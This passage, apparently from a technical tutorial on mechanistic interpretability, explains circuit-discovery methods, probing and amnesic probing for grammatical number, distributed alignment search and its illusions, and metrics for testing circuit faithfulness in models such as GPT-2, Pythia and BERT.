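An estimate that is too low can exclude an important head from the candidates. On the name-completion task, one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The reliability score of 1.32 flagged this estimate as unreliable, and the correction raised it to 0.404, moving the head up to 12th.

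### Searching for a circuit

A list of scores is not yet a circuit. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, searches for one by removing edges from the full model and testing each removal with an exact patch:

1. Represent the model as a graph of components and the edges between them. Choose a set of prompt pairs, an output measure and a threshold.
2. Start at the output and work backwards, so that each component comes up only after everything that reads from it.
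3. For each edge into the current component, replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted run. Keep the edges already removed at their corrupted values.
4. Measure how much further the output moves from that of the full model. If the change is below the threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue to the input. The edges that remain, and the components they connect, are the circuit.

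The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it removes heads. Suppose two heads each carry the subject's number to "cabinet" and either is enough. Removing the first has no effect because the second still works, so ACDC drops it. Removing the second now breaks the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit therefore contains only the second head, and the reverse order would have kept only the first.

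The search can also keep parts that cancel each other. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy circuit in which one part computes the right answer alone and two others cancel. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct, so a search that tests one removal at a time keeps all three parts. The same could happen with two attention heads that write opposite amounts to the logit difference. Even guaranteeing that no single remaining part can be removed requires repeated passes, and the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of edges, up to about a billion tests for GPT-2 small.

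EAP avoids this sequence of tests by scoring every edge in the intact model and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Haklay and colleagues note that Syed and colleagues found that EAP outperformed ACDC, even though EAP only approximates ACDC's patches. This may be because ACDC tests most edges in a model it has already altered.

A third approach learns which edges to keep. Each edge $e$ gets a mask $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and carries the mixture

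$$m_e\, z_e + (1 - m_e)\, z_e^*,$$

where $z_e$ is its normal value and $z_e^*$ its corrupted one. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

$$D(\text{full model}, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_e m_e.$$

The first term keeps the output close to the full model's, the second penalises larger numbers of edges, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After training, a cutoff on the mask values determines which edges are kept. Because all the masks change together, this method can remove two cancelling edges that ACDC would keep. It still tends to keep only one of two redundant heads, because including the second increases the penalty without bringing the output closer to the full model's. It also requires a training run for each behaviour, and the result can depend on $\lambda$ and on where the optimisation starts.

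### Keeping positions separate

Many automated searches add up an edge's scores over all token positions. Scores with opposite signs then cancel, so an edge that scores +1.0 at "keys" and −0.9 at "cabinet" gets a total of 0.1 and looks unimportant. Small scores also accumulate, so an edge that scores 0.1 at each of five positions gets 0.5 and outranks one that scores 0.4 at the only position where it matters.

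Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on name completion in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while repeating the ranking on different subsets of the data changed 3.9%. Ranking edges by their sum over positions instead of their largest value changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when the ranking was repeated on different subsets of the data.

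Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions. To score the edge from "keys" to a head working at "cabinet", it replaces the key or value vector that the head reads from "keys", recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient at the output. On a task that involves completing ranges of years, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ordinary EAP and had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

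Averaging over prompts then requires each position to play the same role in every prompt. This is easy with prompts from one template, such as "The guard near the doctors", but not with natural sentences of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject or the preposition, and add up the scores within each span. A language model can do the labelling. When they also showed it which tokens had large gradients, the circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so a set that mixed "The keys to the cabinet" with "Near the cabinet, the keys" would need to be split.

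### What the user has to choose

None of these methods is fully automatic, because the user must first choose the graph, which limits what the search can find. If the graph's smallest parts are attention heads and whole MLP layers, the search cannot show that a few neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural.

The metric determines which effects count, just as it does for single patches. The user must also decide whether to rank edges by signed score or by absolute size. Ranking by signed score leaves out components that work against the right verb, even though those components help produce the full model's output.

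The replacement values also matter. In a study of gender bias, Haklay and colleagues used averages over four kinds of prompts so that the circuit would not depend on a single contrast.

The threshold sets the size of the circuit. Small errors can accumulate because ACDC compares each removal with the current circuit. If 500 removals each lower the logit difference by 0.008, none exceeds a threshold of 0.01, but together they could lower it by 4.0 and reverse the model's answer. Comparing every removal with the full model prevents this, but then the edges tested first use up most of the allowed drop. Reporting how well circuits of many sizes perform is more informative than picking one threshold. The circuits can also change with the sample of prompts (see the section on testing a candidate circuit).

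*Beyond Patching* tries to remove the dependence on a corrupted prompt. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, computes the gradients of the model's weights for several paraphrases of each prompt. Within each layer, it looks for directions that these gradients share, and ranks heads and MLP weight matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it did about as well as the EAP methods or better. But the result now depends on the choice of task loss and paraphrases instead of the choice of corrupted prompt. The method also ranks whole heads and matrices, so researchers would still need patching to find individual neurons.

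### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same models and tasks. Its circuit evaluation measures faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, at a range of circuit sizes. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

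- CPR is the area under the curve, with edges chosen by signed score. Higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the edges that oppose the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.
- CMD is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, with edges chosen by absolute size. Lower is better, and a circuit that outperforms the full model also loses points.

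Zhang and Wang ran MIB's official evaluation on name completion, multiple-choice questions (MCQA) and school science questions (ARC-Easy). Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 1.19, 0.035 | 1.83, 0.032 | 2.24, 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27, 0.041 | 1.64, 0.019 | 1.76, 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.86, 0.086 | 1.15, 0.070 | 1.33, 0.027 |
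| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28, 0.045 | 3.29, 0.054 | 2.15, 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.47, 0.071 | 1.58, 0.078 | 1.97, 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.43, 0.037 | 1.60, 0.043 | 1.94, 0.017 |

The multi-step correction had the best scores on both measures in five of the six settings. EAP-IG beat EAP on CPR in every setting, but was worse on CMD in all three Gemma settings. It was therefore better at finding edges that support the right answer, but not consistently better at reproducing the model's behavior. CMD is the more relevant score for a question about mechanism. These results come from the developers of the best-scoring method, cover only six settings and have no error bars, so they are weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

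A method can score well on individual components without finding good circuits, and vice versa. GIM, another method that modifies the gradient of the attention softmax, aims to find faithful circuits. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching for the most important heads on twelve of thirteen tasks, but they do not take this as a reason to reject it for finding circuits.

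### From a shortlist to exact patches

Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses and suggests checking the highest-scoring components with exact patches. For pythia-1b, patching the top 500 combinations of neuron and position on 400 prompt pairs would take 200,000 forward passes per direction, about a thousandth of the full sweep.

Exact patches remove false positives from the shortlist, but they can't recover a component that was left off it. The list should therefore be considerably longer than the expected circuit. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the 20 heads that attribution patching ranked highest included 95% of the true top 20. On year-range completion in the same model, the figure was only 49%, and five corrected steps raised it to 54%.

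Researchers can use the reliability score to add some of the missing candidates, particularly components with a low estimate and a high score. They can find others by running attribution patching in both directions, since a gradient near zero at one prompt may be large at the other. They can also patch a random sample of components with low estimates exactly. If several turn out to matter, the shortlist is too short or the estimate is unsuitable for that part of the model. A follow-up by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) similarly uses a few exact measurements to learn the estimate's systematic errors and correct the estimates for unpatched components.

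## Probing for grammatical number and testing whether the model uses it

Patches and gradient estimates show which activations affect the verb, but not what those activations represent. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, can show where in the network the subject's number is available. Finding out whether the model uses it there requires further experiments.

### Training a probe at each layer and position

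For grammatical number, the usual probe is a linear classifier. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, write it as

$$p(\text{singular} \mid r_{t,l}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot r_{t,l} + b),$$

where $r_{t,l}$ is the model's vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only the vector $\theta$ and the number $b$, and leaves the model's own weights alone. The probe can therefore read number only along one direction, $\theta$. To map where number is available, researchers do the following:

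1. Run the model on a large set of prompts and save the residual stream at one position after one layer.
2. Train the probe to predict the subject's number on some of the prompts.
3. Measure its accuracy on the others, preferably with nouns that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for every layer and position.

For "The keys to the cabinet" in pythia-1b, this takes 80 probes, one for each combination of five positions and sixteen layers.

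Accuracy does not show how confident a probe is, so Lasri and colleagues measure how much the probe reduces uncertainty about number. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the uncertainty without the activations is one bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 leaves $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits, of uncertainty, so it has extracted 0.85 bits.

At the subject, a probe should do well from the start, because "key" and "keys" have different embeddings. At "cabinet", it should do no better than chance until an attention head brings the subject's number there. This holds only if the distractors are balanced, as described earlier. Otherwise, the probe could score well by reading the distractor's number.

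The resulting map suggests where to patch. If accuracy at "cabinet" jumps after layer 9, the attention heads in layer 9 are good candidates. If accuracy rises at "to" a few layers earlier, the signal may pass through that position. Probes trained on the outputs of single heads can narrow the search. Low accuracy can help rule out locations, because a model cannot use information that is absent, but a linear probe can miss number information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

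### The probe may have learned the task itself

With only sixteen subject nouns, a probe could memorise the number of each noun form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe has to memorise the labels word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

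They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can learn random labels nearly as well as real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

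A control task for agreement could give each subject noun a random label, with "key" and "keys" labelled independently, and train a probe at "cabinet" to predict the label. High accuracy would suggest that the subject's identity had reached "cabinet" along with its number.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but always has the same label in a control task. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table, which is not true of a real linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read from a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is still a common baseline, and *Understanding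 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that the probe may be exploiting spurious features. Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes that read the same activations. For subject number, testing on unseen nouns is a more direct check for memorisation.

### The model may not use what the probe reads

Even a selective probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to calculate $a^2 + b$ modulo 113. This task doesn't require $b^2$, but a linear probe recovered it from the model's activations with 100% accuracy. The model has to represent $b$, and if it represents each value of $b$ distinctly, a probe can learn to map those values to $b^2$.

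Similarly, in subject-verb agreement, an attention head might copy the subject's number to "cabinet" because it helps predict a later pronoun, while the verb prediction depends on a signal from another head. A probe would find the number at "cabinet" whether or not the model uses it there to predict the verb.

Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the information and measuring what happens to the model's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, first train a linear probe and then delete the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction:

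$$r' = r - \frac{\theta \cdot r}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta.$$

For example, if $r = (3, 4)$ and $\theta = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Another probe may still be able to read the property along a different direction, so researchers train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat this until a probe does no better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

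They applied it to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 transformer that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
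|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could predict fairly well where phrases start, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy much more than removing random directions, so BERT probably uses it. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random was almost as harmful.

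Despite these results, BERT may still use phrase boundaries in some layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, the removal had some effect in the middle of the network. A model may use a property in one layer and still carry it to the last layer without using it there.

Removal can also take out too much. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model, retrained its final step and measured whether performance recovered. It did for most properties, but only partly for grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes the direction between the class averages, and LEACE calculates a transformation that erases all linearly readable information about the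 property. Random removal affected the model more than INLP did in two of three cases, but never more than the newer methods did.

More precise removal does not help when removing the property also damages something else the model needs. Lepori and colleagues used LEACE to erase $b^2$ from their arithmetic model. Its accuracy fell, even though it never uses $b^2$, because the erasure also damaged the representation of $b$. In an agreement experiment, removing number from "keys" could similarly damage other information about the noun, so a general fall in performance would not show that the model uses number. It would be better evidence if the model still predicted a verb but confused "is" and "are".

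### Where BERT uses the subject's number

Lasri and colleagues applied amnesic probing to number agreement in a twelve-layer BERT model. They used Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected, replaced each verb with a blank and checked whether BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. They trained separate probes for nouns, visible verbs and blanks.

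The probes could predict number from nouns and visible verbs almost perfectly in every layer. At the blank, they couldn't predict it before the first layer, because the blank looks the same whichever verb it replaces. By layer 7, they could recover nearly all of the information there.

Removing number at the subject harmed agreement up to layer 8, while removing it at the blank did so only after layer 9. This suggests that information about number moves from the subject to the blank before layer 8. It also suggests that the probe results alone would have been misleading. A probe could read number at the blank by layer 7, yet removing it there did little harm, presumably because later layers could still fetch it from other positions.

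BERT also appears to encode number differently for nouns and verbs. Deleting the verb directions from a noun did not hurt agreement, nor did deleting the noun directions from the blank. A probe trained on nouns could therefore miss the signal BERT uses to choose a verb. The test is also a useful control, because it shows that removing directions at these positions does not automatically break the model.

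They then blocked attention to find how information about the subject's number reaches the blank. Accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points when the blank could not attend directly to the subject, but by up to 40 when no token could. Much of the information therefore seems to pass through other words. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect in either experiment, so the transfer does not depend on any one layer. But blocking attention to a noun removes everything the other tokens could learn from it, not just its number.

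BERT can also route information through words that come after the verb. In a model such as GPT-2 or Pythia, the only intermediate tokens it could pass through are those between the subject and the verb. Later sections cover more recent studies of number in models of this type, including work on a one-dimensional number channel in pythia-1b and a number direction in Gemma.

### Circuit probing in GPT-2

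A linear probe adds a new classifier to the model. Circuit probing, which Lepori and colleagues developed, instead looks for a part of the model that already separates singular from plural subjects. It works on one attention or MLP block at a time:

1. Attach an on-off switch to each neuron in the block, where "neuron" here means a column of one of its weight matrices. Keep the weights fixed.
2. Train the switches so that the block's outputs are similar for subjects of the same number and different for subjects of different number. Penalise each switch that stays on.
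3. Pick one output at random for each number, and classify new prompts by which of the two their output resembles more.
4. Turn off the neurons that the search selected, restore the rest of the block and test agreement.

The classifier in step 3 is deliberately simple, so it has little capacity to learn the task itself. In the arithmetic model, circuit probing classified $b^2$ with 54.9% accuracy and the linear probe with 100%, where chance was 50%.

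Lepori and colleagues then applied circuit probing to the last token before the verb in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, using prompts with one distractor. In both models, linear probes could decode the subject's number from early layers onwards. Circuit probing accuracy for MLP blocks rose later, after layer 6 (counting from 0) in GPT-2 Small and around layer 7 in GPT-2 Medium. MLP blocks cannot take information from other positions, so Lepori and colleagues suggest that the necessary information reaches the last token at about this point. The linear probe results make this less certain, because the number may already be present in earlier layers but too weak, compared with other information, for the MLP blocks to distinguish singular from plural.

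Ablation gave a clear result only in GPT-2 Small. Turning off the selected neurons in the layer 6 attention block substantially reduced agreement, including on sentences with two distractors, while turning off the same number of random neurons did not. In GPT-2 Medium, agreement dropped slightly at the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18, but no block produced a drop large enough to identify a circuit on which agreement depended.

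Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks in GPT-2 Medium may redundantly calculate the subject's number. Turning off the neurons in layers 7 and 18 together would test this, as with the two redundant heads discussed earlier. But the mechanism could also be spread so thinly over many blocks that a search within one block cannot isolate it, or the search may have failed. Lepori and colleagues warn that circuit probing cannot yet show that a computation is absent.

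GPT-2 Medium does seem to have a clearer bottleneck in its earlier layers. In another experiment, they used the distractor in prompts such as "the farmer near the parents" to search for the neurons that identify a noun's own number, and found them in the first MLP layers of both models. Turning these neurons off reduced agreement with the subject almost to chance, which suggests that the same neurons process both nouns. The apparent redundancy in GPT-2 Medium may therefore begin only after the model has identified the noun's number.

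### Swapping one direction

Deleting number leaves the model with an activation that is neither singular nor plural. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead replaces a singular value with a plural one, or the reverse. It looks for a direction $v$ of length 1 along which this swap changes the model's answer:

1. Choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream at "cabinet" after layer 9, and start with a random $v$.
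2. Run both prompts of a minimal pair and measure the activations along $v$. Call the values $p_A$ for the prompt with "key" and $p_B$ for the one with "keys".
3. Run the "keys" prompt again, replacing its activation $a_B$ with $a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$.
4. Measure the logit difference between "is" and "are", and use gradient descent to adjust $v$ so that the swap moves it further towards "is".
5. Repeat this over many pairs and in both directions, then test $v$ on pairs with new nouns.

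In pythia-1b's residual stream, the swap changes the value along $v$ and leaves the other 2,047 dimensions unchanged. DAS is less likely than a probe to pick out information that has no effect, because it learns from the verb the model predicts rather than from labels. In the arithmetic model, a variant of DAS correctly found no role for $b^2$.

DAS requires a hypothesis about how the property determines the output. Lepori and colleagues object that nobody can specify such a hypothesis for language modelling as a whole. But for a single contrast, the hypothesis can be as simple as saying that the subject's number determines whether "is" or "are" is more probable.

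*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with linear probes and other methods for finding a direction, using a range of linguistic tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It measured how strongly intervening along each direction changed the models' behaviour, and DAS had the strongest effect. This is partly expected, because DAS trains on the behaviour that the comparison measures, while a probe trains only to predict a label. A strong effect also does not prove that the model normally uses the direction.

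### How a swap can activate a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how DAS can find a direction that changes the answer in the expected way although the model does not normally use it. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. Applied to agreement, let the input $x$ be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The hidden units and the output are

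$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3,$$

where a positive $y$ favours "is". Unit $h_1$ contains the subject's number, but the output ignores it. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output.

We now patch values from the singular run, where $h = (1, 0, 1)$, into the plural run, where $h = (-1, 0, -1)$ and $y = -1$.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
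|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_3$ | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |

The last patch changes only $h_1$ and $h_2$, but it reverses the answer as completely as patching $h_3$. The value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the singular run and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the plural run, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$. The runs differ along $v$ only because of $h_1$, but the patch puts half of the change into $h_2$, raising it from 0 to 1. The output doubles $h_2$ and therefore changes sign. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network represents number along $v$.

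MLP layers in transformers have many dimensions that can serve as $h_1$. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations, or three quarters, have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the name-completion task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, and swapped its value to make the model prefer the wrong name. They did this in the MLP at layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100% cancels the preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it.

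| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

For the MLP layer, the disconnected part is the part that does not affect the layer's output. The residual stream has no such part, so Makelov and colleagues used the part that does not affect where the three main name mover heads attend. In the MLP layer, the swap had a large effect even though replacing the whole layer's activation did not. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer, but the effect remained in the residual stream. After replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they also found a direction with a stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction cannot be evidence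 of something the layer has learned.

### The dispute and the checks that follow from it

Whether to call the MLP direction an illusion depends on what counts as the model's real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the three-unit example, rotating the axes makes $v$ the direction that carries the signal and turns the original $h_3$ into a combination of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with those of other components, which seem to have different functions.

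Alternatively, the MLP layer may contain two signals about the names that normally cancel, and the swap may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. It would be surprising if all those layers contained meaningful signals that happened to cancel. Patrawala and colleagues found that cancellation between whole layers is common in some models, but this does not show that it also occurs within single MLP layers.

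Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides disagree about what a disconnected part proves, but if an effect disappears without that part, the swap is at least doing something that the component as a whole does not do on those prompts.

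Several checks help when DAS finds a direction for the subject's number:

- Patch the whole component as well. If the direction changes the verb but the whole component does not, the swap may have activated a dormant pathway or separated two signals that normally cancel.
- In an MLP layer, remove the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores and repeat the swap.
- Compare how far singular and plural prompts differ along the remaining part and along the part just removed. A direction that carries the signal should separate them along the part that affects the output.
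- Test on nouns and sentence templates that DAS has not seen. Makelov and colleagues found that it overfitted when the training data contained only a few names.
- Search in the residual stream where possible. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it, so a swap there cannot add a signal alongside one that bypasses the patch.
- Identify the components that write to the direction and those that read from it. In the name-completion task, the S-inhibition heads wrote to the residual-stream direction. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

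For agreement, the last check would be to patch the heads that appear to bring the subject's number to "cabinet" and measure whether the value along the direction changes there. Holding that value fixed while patching the same heads should then remove most of their effect on the verb.

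## Testing a candidate circuit

A circuit search produces a set of components even when those components don't explain the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the result. A circuit should be faithful, meaning it performs the task as well as the whole model. It should also be complete, meaning it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal, meaning it contains no irrelevant ones.

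### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the set of the model's components and $C$ the candidate circuit. $F(S)$ is the average logit difference when researchers ablate every component outside the set $S$, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$.

To test faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the result with the intact model:

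$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \approx 1.$$

To test completeness, they choose a group $K$ of the circuit's components and ablate it twice, once in the circuit running alone and once in the full model. If the circuit leaves nothing out, the two results should match:

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K) \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C.$$

To test minimality, they ablate everything outside the circuit and then check each component $v$ that remains. Ablating $v$ should make a clear difference, at least after some group $K$ of other components has gone:

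$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))| \gg 0 \quad \text{for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}.$$

An invented example shows why the groups matter. Suppose two heads each copy the subject's grammatical number to the position of "cabinet", writing +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. An MLP layer adds the two signals, limits the sum to between −1 and +1, and contributes 2.30 times the result to the logit difference between "is" and "are". Mean ablation over balanced prompts sets a head's signal to zero. Suppose also that a search has found head 1 and the MLP layer but missed head 2. The table gives the logit differences after "The key to the cabinet".

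| Ablated from the circuit's components | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Head 1 | 2.30 | 0 |
| The MLP | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 and the MLP | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is faithful, since it reproduces the full 2.30 without head 2. But it is incomplete, because removing head 1 breaks the circuit but not the model. Someone who relied on this circuit would wrongly predict that removing head 1 from the model destroys agreement.

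Yao and colleagues describe a simpler completeness test, in which ablating the whole circuit should do as much damage as ablating every component under consideration. The incomplete circuit passes this test (last row) because both heads act through the MLP, so only ablating part of the circuit reveals the backup.

Adding head 2 makes the circuit complete, but ablating either head alone then changes nothing, so a minimality test that removed one component at a time would reject both. The formula avoids this by letting researchers ablate head 2 first and then head 1, which lowers the logit difference by 2.30.

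Testing every group is rarely possible. The 26 heads in the name-completion circuit form about 67 million groups, so failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. Many papers do not attempt minimality. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

With the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$, a logit difference of zero counts as complete failure. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, instead sets the zero point at the output with every component corrupted, as in the normalised recovery score for activation patching.

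The plain ratio and the normalised score can differ considerably. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are +2.30 and −2.30 and the circuit's is +1.38, the plain ratio is 60%, while the normalised score is 3.68/4.60, or 80%. A circuit with no components would have a plain ratio of −100% and a normalised score of 0%.

A higher faithfulness target requires a larger circuit. Elimadi took a GPT-2 small model that had been further trained on web text, ranked its 32,491 edges with EAP-IG, and counted how many were needed to reach several levels of faithfulness when completing names. Reaching 85% took 1,000 edges, 90% took 4,000, and 95% took 16,000, about half of the total. These counts are rough because the experiment tried only certain circuit sizes, and a better ranking might need fewer edges. Even so, a claim that a behaviour depends on a small circuit means little unless it states how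 faithful the circuit is.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues score circuits differently, using an agreement gap, $G$, which is the average logit difference between the two verbs. $G^b$ is the gap on one prompt of each pair, such as "The key to the cabinet", and $G^s$ is the gap on the other, with the verbs subtracted in the same order.

A circuit is necessary to the extent that mean ablation shrinks the gap towards zero:

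$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}.$$

It is sufficient to the extent that swapping in its activations from the other prompt moves the gap to that prompt's value, which reverses the preferred verb:

$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}.$$

In the invented model, where the gaps are +2.30 and −2.30, the scores are as follows:

| Component | Gap after mean ablation | Necessity | Gap after the swap | Sufficiency |
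|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.30 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Both heads | 0 | 100% | −2.30 | 100% |
| The MLP | 0 | 100% | −2.30 | 100% |

Head 1 looks irrelevant under mean ablation but important under the swap. Mean ablation removes head 1's signal, and head 2 still produces the preference for "is". The swap makes head 1 push against head 2, which cancels the preference. When the two gaps are equal and opposite, a sufficiency of 50% corresponds to a gap of zero, so the preference has disappeared but not reversed.

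The MLP scores 100% on both measures, although it depends on the heads for the subject's number. If researchers ablated everything else, its faithfulness would be zero. A circuit can therefore score as sufficient without being able to do the task alone, because the rest of the model stays intact during the swap. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency over faithfulness because it is hard to define what lies outside a circuit, especially when evaluating a single component. They apply both measures to a small circuit in pythia-1b, which the next section covers.

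"Sufficiency" and "necessity" have another meaning in guides to activation patching, where denoising tests sufficiency and noising tests necessity. Suppose a researcher uses "The key to the cabinet" as the clean prompt and replaces a head's activation with the one from "The keys to the cabinet". In those guides this is noising, a test of necessity, but Yao and colleagues would call it a test of sufficiency. An author therefore needs to say which activations changed, what replaced them, and whether the rest of the model was intact or ablated.

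### The score depends on the ablation

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the model's logit difference when the other heads were ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test with small changes to the method, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
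|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads | Ablate individual edges | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with their mean | Use activations from another prompt | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Keep heads only at the positions the circuit specifies | Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

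A circuit is usually a claim about connections, so it matters whether a test ablates heads or edges. Ablating whole heads outside the circuit keeps every connection between the remaining heads, even those that aren't part of the circuit. Ablating edges removes these too. Miller and colleagues argue that edge ablation at specific positions best matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed. With that method, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did and so also failed to reproduce the model.

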